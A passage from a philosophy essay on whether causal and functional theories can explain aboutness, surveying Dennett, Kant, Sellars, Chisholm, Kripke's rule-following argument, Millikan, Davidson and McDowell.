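Dennett can answer this by separating the act of interpreting from the facts that make an interpretation succeed. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that how well it would work is an objective matter. A castaway whom nobody ever sees has beliefs as long as the intentional stance would predict what she does, just as a picture can have a pattern that nobody has noticed. This stops the regress, because no actual interpreter is needed. Dennett also says that anyone who observes and makes predictions must regard herself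 as an intentional system, but that wouldn't stop the regress on its own, since regarding oneself in some way is a further belief.

Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, raises a related objection that still stands, arguing that Dennett can't explain the intentional stance without circularity. Dennett explains beliefs as what we can discern only from that stance, so he can't then explain the stance as treating something as having beliefs and desires.

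Dennett could try to describe the stance as a mechanical procedure. A chess program can list the possible replies to each move and pick the one with the best score, and a programmer can describe every step without mentioning belief. But calling this a prediction of what an opponent will do, given the information she has, implies that the program's states are about her. Dennett pointed out in 1971 that having information, in the sense he needed, is as much an intentional notion as believing. So he can stop the regress, but he hasn't defined belief without presupposing aboutness. This is a bigger problem if he wants to explain what aboutness is than if he only wants to say which things have beliefs.

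Slors proposes to break the circle by describing what people do when they use words such as "believes" and "wants". He builds on work by Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, who hold that selection gives animals a basic, contentless directedness towards things, and that thoughts with content came later, through shared human practices. His proposal implies that only humans can take the intentional stance, whereas Dennett allowed that other animals can too. It also needs to explain what makes some uses of "believes" correct and others incorrect, because a list of when people use the word would include their mistakes.

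## Kant and Sellars on judging and being caused to respond

People sometimes respond mistakenly to what is around them. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Immanuel Kant argued that judging is more than responding, which gave later philosophers a reason to doubt that causes alone can explain aboutness.

Kant gives the example of a person who lifts a heavy object, say a sack. She might say that whenever she holds up the sack, she feels weight, or she might say that the sack is heavy. According to Kant, in the first case she reports only that two experiences have occurred together in her, however often this has happened. When she says that the sack is heavy, she claims that the weight belongs to the sack, whatever state she is in.

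The difference matters when people disagree. If her brother's arms are numb and he feels nothing when he lifts the sack, they can both report their feelings truthfully. But if she says the sack has weight and he says it doesn't, one of them is wrong.

The example isn't perfect, because "I feel weight when I hold up the sack" is also a judgement. It makes a claim about her, and she could be misremembering. Kant's contrast is clearer if we compare judging with merely associating. If sacks and weight have gone together in her experience, the sight of a sack may make her brace her arms, but in doing so she hasn't said or thought anything that her brother could deny.

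### Synthesis and spontaneity

Kant explains the difference by what the thinker does. Elsewhere in the *Critique of Pure Reason* he distinguishes receptivity, the capacity to receive representations, from spontaneity, the power to know an object through them. The person's senses give her a brown patch, a rough texture and a strain in her arms. To judge that the sack is heavy, she has to combine these as belonging to one thing. Kant calls this combining "synthesis" and holds that it can never come through the senses. By "spontaneity" he means that the combining is her own act rather than something the sack does to her, not that she can combine them however she likes.

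Synthesis also requires a single thinker. If one person thinks of the sack and another thinks of weight, nobody has judged that the sack is heavy. Kant says it must be possible for "I think" to accompany all of a person's representations. Someone who lifts the sack and judges that it is heavy doesn't have to be thinking about herself, but she must be able to recognise both thoughts as hers.

Patricia Kitcher cites Kant's description of judging as the act through which representations first become cognitions of an object. In *Giving a Damn*, Haugeland similarly takes the first half of Kant's argument to show that any object of intuition must be a possible object of judgement. On this reading, a person's sensations are about an object, such as a sack, only because she can make judgements about it.

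One might object that brains combine colours, shapes and sounds all the time without anyone judging anything. Kant allowed for such processes. He said that one kind of imagination follows laws of association, and he left its study to psychology. He thought association explains only why one experience follows another in a particular person, as when a word reminds two people of different things. But this leaves open whether a more complicated causal process could amount to judging, and showing that the senses don't do the combining doesn't show that the brain can't.

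### What the sceptic wants

Kant comes closer to this question at the end of the argument, when he discusses the categories. These are very general concepts, such as cause, which he thinks all experience of objects requires. He considers the proposal that the categories are only dispositions that our Creator implanted in us, and that the Creator also arranged for nature to agree with them. Suppose a person finds ice on a pond after a cold night. On this proposal, she can't help thinking that the cold caused the ice, because she was made that way, and she is right.

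Kant objects that she could then say only that she can't help thinking of the cold and the ice as connected, not that they are connected in the object. He writes that this "is exactly what the sceptic most desires", presumably thinking of David Hume, who traced the idea of a necessary connection to habit. Kant adds that nobody can argue with a person about something that depends only on how she is made.

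If we replace the Creator with natural selection, the proposal resembles a function theory. A function theorist could reply that Kant confuses the origin of a thought with what the thought claims. Even if the person is built to think that cold causes ice, her thought is about the cold and the ice, not about how she is built. This is a good reply if the theorist can already explain how the state got its content. But if the disposition is supposed to explain the content, the theorist can't assume that the state is about causes. Kant's argument also concerns only the necessity of a few general concepts, and he doesn't claim that someone with an inborn fear of snakes has no thoughts about snakes.

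Kant's solution was that the mind prescribes the categories to nature, which it can do only because nature, as we know it, consists of appearances. Many later philosophers wanted to keep his contrast between judging and associating without accepting this solution.

### Thermometers and neckties

Suppose someone has trained a parrot to squawk "this is green" whenever it sees something green. A thermometer responds just as reliably to temperature. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a set of lectures from 1956, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) asks what a person must add to such a reliable response for her words "this is green" to express knowledge.

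He sets two requirements:

- The report has authority, so that other people can infer from her making it that something green is there.
- She recognises this authority, which means she knows that such reports are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions, such as daylight.

The parrot's squawk could have authority, since its owner can learn from it that there is something green in the room. But the parrot doesn't know that its squawks are reliable. Sellars concludes that nobody can know even a simple fact by observation without knowing many other things.

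Sellars illustrates this with John, a young man who sells neckties and has only ever looked at them in good light. When electric lighting is installed in his shop, John calls a blue tie green, and a customer takes him outside to show him that it is blue. Indoors, John is still inclined to call the tie green, but he learns to say that it "looks green". On Sellars's account, the same idea, that the tie is green, is involved both in seeing that a tie is green and in cases where it merely looks green. John endorses this idea when he says he sees that the tie is green, but not when he says it only looks green.

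This gives Sellars a way to understand error. The tie's false appearance has content because John could have made the corresponding claim, and he can withhold it when he has a reason to. A thermometer next to a stove gives a misleading reading of the room's temperature, and it can't take the stove into account.

Sellars says that when we call someone's state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people give and ask for reasons to justify what they say. "The tie is green" implies that the tie is coloured and rules out that it is red all over. If a customer doubts that the tie is green, John can answer that he looked at it outdoors. Sellars thinks that trying to analyse facts about knowledge entirely in other terms is a mistake like the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed error of defining goodness in terms of natural facts.

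His second requirement seems to lead to a regress. John can know by looking that a tie is green only if he knows that his reports are reliable. He presumably learned this from earlier observations, but those would have required the same knowledge. Sellars replies that John needs the knowledge only now. He can remember that certain ties were green when he called them green, even if he was too young at the time to know it. This stops the regress, but it relies on memories that few people could recall.

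These are requirements for knowledge, and a thought can be about something without being knowledge. John's first report, that the blue tie was green, was false, so it wasn't knowledge, but it was still about the tie's colour. To draw a conclusion about aboutness, Sellars also needs the premise that nobody has the *concept* of green without being able to use it in this way.

### The Myth of the Given

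Sellars argues for something close to this claim by attacking what he calls the Myth of the Given. In one form, this is the idea that some knowledge comes to people simply through the effect things have on them and supports everything else they know, while presupposing no other knowledge. His first target is the theory of sense data, according to which a person who looks at a tomato is directly aware of a red patch in her experience. He thinks that the usual versions of this theory combine three claims:

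A. If a person senses a red patch, she knows without inference that it is red.

B. The ability to sense red patches is not acquired.

C. The ability to know facts such as *this is red* is acquired.

These claims can't all be true. If sensing a red patch involves knowing that it is red, and people can sense red patches without learning to, then they can know that a patch is red without learning to, which contradicts C.

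Giving up B means saying that babies learn to sense colours, so sense data would no longer resemble pains and tickles. Giving up C means saying that people can classify things before they learn anything, which most empiricists didn't want to say. Sellars gives up A. People have sensations of red, and can't see that a tomato is red without them, but having the sensation isn't yet knowing anything.

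Sellars also argues that if an experience can't be false, it can't be true either. Sensations, like Grice's smoke, are neither. He explains the appeal of A by pointing out that a person can be wrong about the colour of a tomato, but it makes no sense to call a tickle mistaken. Philosophers concluded from this that sensations were an especially secure kind of knowledge.

A critic who believes in inborn concepts will reject C instead. Sellars replies that people tend to confuse responding differently to red things with being aware that they are red. He holds that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts depends on language, a view he calls "psychological nominalism". If a child had to notice that several things were red to acquire the concept of red, she would already need the concept. This objection works against anyone who says that children get their concepts by noticing resemblances,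 but not against Dharmakīrti, who says that images of different fires lead to the same judgement without anyone first noticing that they are alike.

One can also reject the Given without separating sensations from concepts as sharply as Sellars does. John McDowell also presents himself as a follower of Kant but criticises Sellars for dividing perception into these two components (deVries 2011, *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*).

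### "Rot" means red

If meaning isn't a matter of responding reliably, we need another account of sentences such as "in German, 'rot' means red". Sellars thinks we use this sentence to tell English speakers that "rot" has the same role in German as "red" has in English. The sentence mentions the German word and uses the English one as a sample. Although it looks like "Cowley adjoins Oxford", he thinks it doesn't report a relation between a word and a colour.

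This explains how "'und' means and" can have the same form as "'rot' means red". "Und" joins sentences, as "and" does in English, and nobody supposes that it stands for an object or that Germans say it in response to one. "Rot" has a different role, part of which is that German speakers tend to say it when they see red things. Sellars agrees that the word couldn't mean red if they didn't, but he denies that "'rot' means red" is shorthand for a description of what causes people to say it.

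The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits Sellars with the first explicit functionalist treatment of states such as beliefs. "Function" here means a role in a system, like that of a pawn in chess, rather than an effect that natural selection favoured. Fodor's objection that no two people draw all the same inferences applies to this account. Sellars can reply that two words need only similar roles to have the same meaning, just as a bottle top can replace a lost pawn. He would have to say how similar the roles must be, and the answer may depend on why we are translating.

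### Jones and the discovery of thoughts

People often think without speaking, so an account of what words mean has to be extended to thoughts. Sellars does this with a story about imaginary ancestors who can talk only about public things, such as rocks and one another's behaviour. They can also say what each other's words mean and whether they are true, but they have no idea that anyone has thoughts.

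A genius called Jones then notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent. If a hungry man says "here is something edible" and eats it, his friends can explain his action by what he said, but other people eat without saying anything. Jones suggests that in both cases an inner episode that resembles speech causes the action.

Sellars compares this to the way physicists explain the behaviour of a gas by supposing that it consists of tiny moving particles. They model the particles on familiar objects, but with some differences. Jones likewise says that inner speech makes no sound and involves no hidden tongue. He still takes it to have meaning, so if the man's remark was about food, so was the thought that led to it.

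Jones teaches the others his theory, and they learn to apply it to themselves. At first a man called Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" because he has noticed himself looking for a coat. Jones applauds when Dick's behaviour supports what he says and frowns when it doesn't, until Dick can report his thoughts without observing himself. Each person therefore has special access to his own thoughts, although the concept of a thought is public. Jones knows nothing about brains, but Sellars allows that thoughts may turn out to be events in the cerebral cortex.

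The story is a plausible account of how a concept of thoughts might arise, and it shows that treating thoughts as inner and private doesn't require the Given. But it begins with people who already speak a meaningful language, so it can't explain how anyone's speech came to be about anything, and Sellars didn't intend it to.

### The exchange with Chisholm

Roderick Chisholm, who had challenged philosophers to define "believes" in non-intentional terms, thought Sellars had the explanation backwards. They discussed the question in letters in 1956, published in 1958 as "Intentionality and the Mental". According to Tsuchiya's *Meaning and Intentionality*, both men still denied that talk of thinking and believing can be reduced to descriptions of behaviour.

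Chisholm held that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, though they would be cruder. But if nobody had thoughts, the noise "Hund" wouldn't mean dog. He concluded that language gets its meaning from thought, so an analysis of "'Hund' means dog" has to mention the thoughts that people express with the word.

Sellars could accept part of this. In the story of Jones, thoughts cause speech, so a person speaks meaningfully because of what she thinks. But he claims that we understand what it is for a thought to be about something by comparing thought with speech. These claims are compatible, just as physicists can explain a gas by its molecules even though they first understood molecules by comparing them with larger objects. Jones's friends seem to understand "'Hund' means dog" before they have any concept of a thought. If so, that sentence can't be a disguised statement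 about thoughts.

Chisholm can reply that the order in which people acquire concepts doesn't settle what depends on what. Jones's friends can know what a word means without knowing what gives it that meaning, just as people knew about water before they knew about hydrogen. A parrot's "Hund" seems to lack meaning because the parrot isn't thinking about a dog. Sellars would say it lacks meaning because the parrot doesn't use the squawk as a word. The parrot doesn't infer anything from it or withdraw it when someone objects. Both explanations fit the parrot equally well, so the example doesn't decide between them.

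Each account also leaves something unexplained. Chisholm takes the aboutness of thoughts as basic. Sellars explains it through the meaning of speech, but describes that meaning by comparing one meaningful word with another.

### The robot that pictures its surroundings

In "Being and Being Known" (1960), Sellars gives causes a larger role. He was responding to followers of Thomas Aquinas, who held that a mind takes on the form of whatever it knows. Sellars agreed that the knower and the known share a form, but argued that one kind of likeness between them has nothing to do with meaning.

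Sellars imagines a robot that sends out radiation and detects what comes back. When it detects reflections from a triangular object, it prints an entry on a tape to record a triangular object at that place and time. Its wiring also makes it print new entries from old ones, following rules of logic and mathematics. If its entries for lightning are regularly followed by entries for thunder, it prints a generalisation connecting the two.

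As the robot moves around, its tape becomes a more detailed map of its surroundings. The tape then corresponds in structure to the world, as the rat's brain cells do to the maze. Sellars calls this "picturing". An engineer could explain the whole process by the wiring and the radiation, without mentioning what any entry means or what the robot ought to print. Sellars thought that human nervous systems picture the world in a similar way. In *A cybernetic theory of persons*, Sachs interprets picturing through the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on feedback, in which a system's actions affect the signals that guide its next actions.

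Sellars distinguishes picturing, which is a relation between two physical things, such as the robot's tape and a storm, from "signifying". Someone who says that one of the robot's entries means *lightning* is classifying the entry by comparing its role with that of the English word.

Sellars aimed to develop "a scientifically oriented, naturalistic realism", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought causes could explain how people come to speak and think as they do, including how training makes them follow rules. He denied only that describing these causes amounts to saying what people's words mean or whether they are justified in using them.

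Picturing also faces the disjunction problem, since a photographer's flash could make the robot print an entry for lightning. A correspondence exists only relative to some way of matching entries with things, and many ways are possible. Sellars could choose the one the engineers built the robot to follow, but then the tape would have only derived intentionality. For an animal, he would need something like natural selection or learning to take the engineers' place. Ruth Millikan, who studied with Sellars, developed this side of his work in her theory of functions.

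### Dogs and babies

Animals are an obvious difficulty for the view that awareness of facts depends on language. A dog that hears its owner pick up the lead will run to the door. We naturally say that the dog expects a walk, and that the dog is mistaken if the owner is only tidying up. But the dog can't give a reason for what it expects.

Kant would explain the dog's behaviour by association. In a letter of 1789 to Marcus Herz, he imagined himself as an animal whose representations follow one another by association and even affect its desires, although it knows nothing through them. Association explains why the dog runs to the door, but it doesn't determine whether the dog is mistaken when there is no walk.

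Sellars has a better answer in his account of picturing. In later work he wrote of "animal representational systems", which map an animal's surroundings and guide what it does. On this view, the dog represents its owner and the door, and passes from one representation to another by association where a person might draw an inference. It has no equivalent of words such as "all", "if" and "not", so it can't consider whether the sound of the lead *always* means a walk.

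This is plausible, but it concedes something to the causal theorist. If the dog's state can misrepresent what is about to happen, a state can be about something without belonging to the space of reasons. Sellars's argument would then apply to judgement and knowledge, but not to every kind of aboutness. A follower of Sellars could reply that the dog's state is "about" a walk only in a weaker sense, but she would have to say what is missing other than the ability to give reasons. Otherwise, the argument would assume its conclusion.

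Babies raise a further problem, because they later learn to give reasons. Sellars warns us not to imagine a child who is learning to speak as if she were an adult in a strange forest on a dark night, who knows there are trees and paths around her even if she can't make them out. The child learns to speak because adults reward and correct what she says until she uses words as they do. She doesn't start with a dim awareness of the kinds of thing there are and then learn their names.

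On the way there, she will make reports that don't meet Sellars's requirements. A two-year-old who points at a dog and says "doggie" has no view about when her reports are reliable. If we apply his standard strictly, she doesn't know there is a dog in front of her, which is hard to believe. We could relax it and require only that she respond to correction, for example by giving up "doggie" when her father tells her the animal is a cat. This fits how gradually children learn. But a trainer can also get a parrot to stop squawking "green" at blue things, so the relaxed standard doesn't separate the child from the parrot unless we can say what makes her change of mind more than a change of habit.

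## Kripke, Davidson and McDowell on whether causes settle what is correct

When a child stops calling a cat "doggie", she seems to be learning what the word means, not just changing a habit. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that this difference is hard to find even in an adult. He based the argument on his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, though scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

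### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He claims that she has always used "plus" for a different operation, which he calls "quus":

- If both numbers are less than 57, *x* quus *y* is the sum of *x* and *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

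Her past answers don't refute him, since 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. If she meant quus and wants to go on as before, she should answer 5. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because everyone has done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can always pick a number larger than any they have added.

Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but he thinks some fact about the woman must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants her perfect knowledge of her past behaviour and of everything that has gone through her mind. He then asks which of these facts made it true that she meant plus. If she can't find one, he concludes that there isn't one. He also concludes that she can't mean plus now, since no fact about her present state makes that true either.

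She might say that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and counting them all together. But she has also used the word "count" only finitely often, so the sceptic can reinterpret that too. A mental image doesn't help. If she pictures a green sample whenever she uses the word "green", he can say that the sample stands for *grue*, which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. She can reply that "green" applies to whatever has the same colour as the sample, but he will reinterpret "same colour", because each instruction she adds also needs an interpretation.

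The philosopher Paul Boghossian points out that the argument relies only on features of content, not on anything special about arithmetic or speech, so it should apply to anything that has content, including thoughts. It therefore applies to Fodor's inner symbols as much as to spoken words.

### Why dispositions seem not to help

The woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her. This fact seems to favour plus, and a causal theorist could say that a person means whichever operation she is disposed to carry out. Kripke makes three objections to this view.

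A person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus for every pair of numbers she could handle and give 5 for the rest. Her dispositions then fit both operations.

She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry when she adds long columns, the simple theory implies that she means an operation for which her wrong answers are right. This is the disjunction problem again. Counting only the answers she would keep after checking would not remove the problem, because people sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one when they check, or accept a bad correction from someone else.

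Finally, a disposition determines what she *will* answer, whereas the fact that she means plus seems to determine what she *should* answer. Kripke writes that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". He imagines someone who writes a meaningless sign, "\*", between pairs of numbers and picks an answer at random each time. If every event has a determining cause, she would give exactly one answer for each pair, just as with "plus". But none of her answers to "\*" could be right or wrong.

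One reply is to consider what she would say in ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no lapses of attention, just as physicists idealise by describing gases whose molecules take up no space. But nobody knows what a person with an enormous brain would say, and she might lose interest in arithmetic altogether. We could stipulate that she goes on following the rule she meant, but we were supposed to learn from the account which rule that is. Lapses raise the same difficulty, since we count forgetting to carry as a lapse because we already take her to be adding. Psychologists might be able to separate her usual procedure from the effects of tiredness without assuming that she is adding. That would help with some errors, but the procedure they found would still be finite.

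### Millikan's hoverflies

Ruth Millikan (1990) looks for the standard of correctness in the history of selection. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* argues that meaning to follow a rule is having the purpose of following it, and that the most basic purposes are biological. A person makes a mistake when she fails to fulfil her purpose.

Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He flies in a straight line that will meet a female's path, rather than turning towards her. Females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second, so he can get the direction from the moving image on his retina. His turn equals the image's angle from the centre of the retina, minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, he should turn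 130 degrees.

Suppose that no female's image has ever moved clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Past successes then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the simple rule except that the male should stay put when the image moves at those speeds. Millikan replies that the exception does not help explain why earlier males caught females. A red, fur-lined coat keeps someone warm because it is lined with fur, not because it is both lined with fur and red. The male's purpose is therefore to follow the simple rule. This would be true even if every male had a blind spot for those speeds, making his dispositions fit the quoverfly rule exactly.

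This is a good answer to the objections about finitude and error, at least for hoverflies. But nobody inherits a rule for addition, so Millikan has to explain how people acquire such purposes. In her example, a rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid anything that tastes like soap. Selection favoured a mechanism that makes rats avoid the taste of whatever they ate before an illness, so this rat now has the purpose of avoiding soap, much as a honeybee's new dance has a function. Similarly, she thinks that inherited ways of forming concepts, together with lessons in arithmetic, give a person the purpose of adding, though she leaves it to psychologists to find out how.

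The solution is therefore incomplete for Kripke's own example. We know which rule explains the hoverflies' success, but we don't know that human learning has the function of extending classroom examples to plus and not to quus. Millikan also assumes that the quoverfly rule is objectively more complicated than the hoverfly rule, and admits that this relies on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. Kripke had rejected an appeal to simplicity, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant only if there is a fact about what they meant. Millikan instead uses simplicity to determine which explanation of past success is true. This seems legitimate for flies, but it is less obvious that one operation on numbers is objectively simpler than another.

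### Does meaning tell anyone what to do?

A different reply is that Kripke's third objection requires too much. If "horse" means *horse*, the word is true only of horses. But as *Semantic Normativity* points out, it doesn't follow that anyone should apply it only to horses. A farmer who wants to cheat a buyer might call his mule a horse. His statement is false because the word still means *horse*, and if he shouldn't have made it, that is because he shouldn't cheat people.

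Anandi Hattiangadi has defended this view at length. *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* summarises her as holding that the only plausible "oughts" here depend on what a speaker wants. Someone who wants to tell the truth or be understood ought to apply "horse" to horses, just as someone who wants to catch a train ought to leave on time. Kripke's wording partly supports her, since he says the woman should answer 125 *if* she intends to accord with her past meaning.

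The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* finds little consensus on this question. *Going on as one ought* notes a middle position, held by Allan Gibbard and Ralph Wedgwood, who accept that meaning is normative but think naturalists can accommodate this.

If Hattiangadi is right, a causal theorist doesn't have to derive an "ought" from causes, but still has to explain why 125 is the correct answer and 5 isn't. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that an account of meaning must do this, and the objections about finitude and error don't rely on an "ought".

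Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus. He says that other people are entitled to describe her as meaning it when her answers agree with theirs. Kripke didn't commit himself to this "sceptical solution". An obvious objection is that a whole community's dispositions are finite and fallible too.

### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson thought that the mind is part of the physical world but that we can't work out what anyone thinks from physical laws. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) he argued that explaining an action by a person's reasons is a way of explaining it causally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* treats this view as one of the two main themes of his work on mind and action. Suppose a woman walks up a hill where she has seen smoke. She wants to check for a fire and to be out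 when her brother visits. Either would be a good reason for the walk, but perhaps she went only because of the smoke. Davidson thought that this "because" must be causal, since she had both reasons and only one of them made her go.

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), combined this with two other claims. He accepted three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. For example, perceptions, calculations and decisions all played a part in sinking the battleship *Bismarck*.
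2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
3. No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

The first two principles seem to imply that strict laws connect decisions with the movements they cause, which contradicts the third. Davidson's solution is that a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. In the 1963 paper he imagined that a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but there are no laws about events reported on page 5. To state a law, meteorologists would have to describe the events in terms of winds and pressures.

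Similarly, if a decision causes an arm to move, a strict law covers the two events, but Davidson thinks the law must describe both in physical terms rather than describe one as a decision. The decision therefore has a physical description, which on his view makes it a physical event. He called this position "anomalous monism". It is monism because it holds that every event is physical, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws govern mental events as such. He adds that mental characteristics depend on physical ones, so two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. It doesn't follow that anyone could define the mental characteristics in physical terms.

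Davidson defends the third principle by arguing that attempts to define belief through behaviour fail in the way Chisholm described. A man who answers "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars shows that he believes it only if he understands the question. Davidson thinks these failures are systematic, because beliefs lead to action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. He also holds that we can attribute beliefs to a person only if we find her largely rational, and that physics has no equivalent requirement. He lists the causal theory of meaning among philosophy's failed attempts at definition.

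The argument is less damaging to Fodor than this suggests. Davidson rules out only strict laws, whereas Fodor's law that horses cause HORSE holds only if other things are equal, like most laws outside physics. Fodor also offers sufficient conditions for meaning, and the failure of the definitions Davidson discusses doesn't show that no such conditions exist.

Critics have objected that anomalous monism makes content causally irrelevant. If a decision falls under a law only when described physically, it seems to have its effects because of its physical properties, whatever it was a decision to do. Davidson replied that events cause one another however we describe them. This is true, but we also want to know whether the woman would have gone up the hill if she had thought the grey stuff was mist. She presumably wouldn't have, and Davidson can say so, since the thought "mist" would have been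 physically different. But he has not explained what gives either physical event its content. When she answers 125, the event has a physical cause and a mental description, but anomalous monism doesn't explain why that description is "adding" and not "quadding".

### An excuse is not a justification

Davidson also held that experience causes beliefs but can't justify them, because only a belief can be a reason for another belief. John McDowell thought that this meant beliefs could be checked only against one another. In *Mind and World* (1994) he defended what he calls "minimal empiricism". *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* describes this as the idea that perceptual experiences justify people in accepting or rejecting beliefs about the world, and don't merely trigger noises. McDowell doubted that a person's thoughts would be about the world at all, let alone amount to knowledge, if nothing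 in experience could count for or against them.

McDowell argues that the world can't constrain thought simply by acting on the senses, because such an impact would give a person at most an excuse for a belief. Suppose a court has banned a man from a town and a tornado drops him there. Nobody can blame him for being in the town, but he still doesn't have permission to be there. Likewise, if something strikes a woman's eyes and makes her believe that there is smoke on the ridge, she may be blameless for believing it, but the impact isn't a reason to think it true.

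McDowell concludes that experience must already involve concepts. When the woman looks at the ridge, it looks to her as if there is smoke there, and she could also judge that there is. She doesn't choose what she sees, so experience is passive in a way that judging isn't. But her seeing involves the same concepts she uses in judging, and she can decline to believe what she seems to see, as Sellars's necktie salesman does indoors.

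One could object that an experience might support a belief even if it represents the world without using concepts. If a visual state represents a tile as square, and the belief is that the tile is square, their contents fit together whether or not the visual state involves the concept of a square. McDowell answers that this could show that the belief is sensible to form, but not that the experience is the *thinker's* reason for it. An engineer can explain why each small movement a skilled cyclist makes in a bend is the right one for keeping his balance, but these explanations are not the cyclist's reasons for moving. McDowell's reply is effective if a reason must be something the thinker can use in deciding what to believe, but less effective against someone who thinks that a two-year-old can see that a dog is there, and be right to believe it, before she can consider any reasons.

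In 1994 McDowell thought that an experience had the same kind of content as a judgement, namely that something is the case. By 2008, as Bronwyn Finnigan explains in a review of a book by Dan Arnold, he had come to hold that an experience has "intuitional" content, which is conceptual but not yet propositional. If a birdwatcher has a cardinal in full view, her experience presents the bird with its colour and shape, but it need not include the claim *that is a cardinal*. She makes this claim when she judges. The revision separates McDowell from Davidson, who took perceptual experience to be a kind of belief, and from Robert Brandom, who disagrees with him about whether experience and perceptual judgement are the same thing. It also helps explain how two people could have the same view of a bird when only one of them can name it. But McDowell still has to explain how an experience can give someone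 a reason if its content isn't a claim.

### What the frog's eye tells the frog

In "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), an essay on Dennett, McDowell addresses the apparent conflict between his view and neuroscience, which explains seeing by processes in the eye and brain. Noë and Thompson reprinted the essay in *Vision and Mind* (2002).

McDowell accepts the title of the 1959 paper "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" as a metaphor. One part of the frog passes signals to another, and it helps to describe the signals as messages about a small moving thing. But no part of the frog tells the *frog* anything. If anything does, it is the frog's surroundings. This is also a metaphor, but the literal truth behind it is that the frog becomes informed that something is moving in front of it.

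McDowell borrows a distinction from Dennett to explain the difference. A brain is a "syntactic engine", because it responds only to the structure of its signals and understands nothing. An animal is a "semantic engine", because it deals with things in its environment. Describing the brain *as if* it interpreted signals is useful because it helps explain how the animal can do what it does. If we opened up a frog and found only a uniform jelly, we could not explain how it catches flies.

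This is an **enabling** explanation, which describes what makes it possible for a creature to see or think. A **constitutive** explanation would describe what seeing or thinking consists in. McDowell accuses Dennett of presenting an enabling explanation as a constitutive one, by treating a person's experience as her access to some of the contents inside her. There are no real contents inside her to access, only signals that theorists describe as if they had content. An account that builds real content out of such descriptions would make real content look doubtful too.

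McDowell thinks Dennett's view also misdescribes what seeing is like. Dennett compares seeing the pages in front of him to having a presentiment, such as the feeling that someone is looking over one's shoulder. But a person who looks at a cat and thinks "that cat is asleep" is thinking of a particular cat, and McDowell holds that she can do so because she sees it. A presentiment could at most give her the thought that some cat of a certain description is asleep nearby.

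The distinction between enabling and constituting is useful, and it applies to any theory that finds contents in the brain without saying what makes them contents. It doesn't refute Millikan. She offers a constitutive account in terms of what the signals passing between a frog's parts did for its ancestors, not one on which the frog's thoughts consist in those signals, and McDowell would need a separate argument against her account. McDowell himself says that we understand a frog's dealings with its surroundings by considering how it manages to live there competently, and Millikan claims to explain what this competence is.

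### Second nature

McDowell also has to explain how responding to reasons could be part of nature. He thinks the difficulty comes from identifying nature with whatever the laws of science describe. If nature contains nothing else, reasons must either reduce to laws or lie outside nature, and he rejects both options. He turns instead to Aristotle's account of how people acquire good character. With the right upbringing, a child learns to notice that someone needs help and to see this as a reason to act. Such habits of thought become her "second nature". McDowell holds that people learn to respond to reasons of every kind in this way, mostly as they learn to speak. This requires no supernatural faculty, since human beings naturally grow up this way.

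McDowell applies a similar idea to Kripke's sceptic. The sceptic assumes that whatever the woman has in mind when she says "plus" needs an interpretation before it can require a particular answer. Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation, and McDowell takes this to be the solution. Someone who has learned to add simply understands "68 + 57" as a question whose answer is 125. Kripke had considered the view that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, which no other facts explain. He thought this view might be irrefutable but left the state mysterious.

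Upbringing explains how a child comes to respond to reasons, but it can't explain how the first people did, because it requires parents who already respond to them. This raises the question of whether McDowell has explained how reasons fit into nature or only declined to. He answers that we should decline part of the demand. He has no objection to an evolutionary account of how animals came to have this kind of upbringing, which would be an enabling explanation. But he denies that we need a constitutive account, which would explain what meaning is using only facts that don't involve meaning. He thinks people feel the need for one only because they assume that nature is nothing but the realm of law, and that dropping this assumption leaves no explanatory gap.

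This works against someone who says that reasons *can't* be natural, because McDowell has described a way they could be. But it doesn't show that asking for an explanation is always confused. One can ask what in the woman's schooling made 125 the correct answer rather than 5 without assuming that nature contains only laws. Millikan asks this kind of question while treating purposes as part of nature, and nothing McDowell says about second nature gives her a reason not to ask it.

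## Arnold's argument that causal explanations of meaning presuppose meaning

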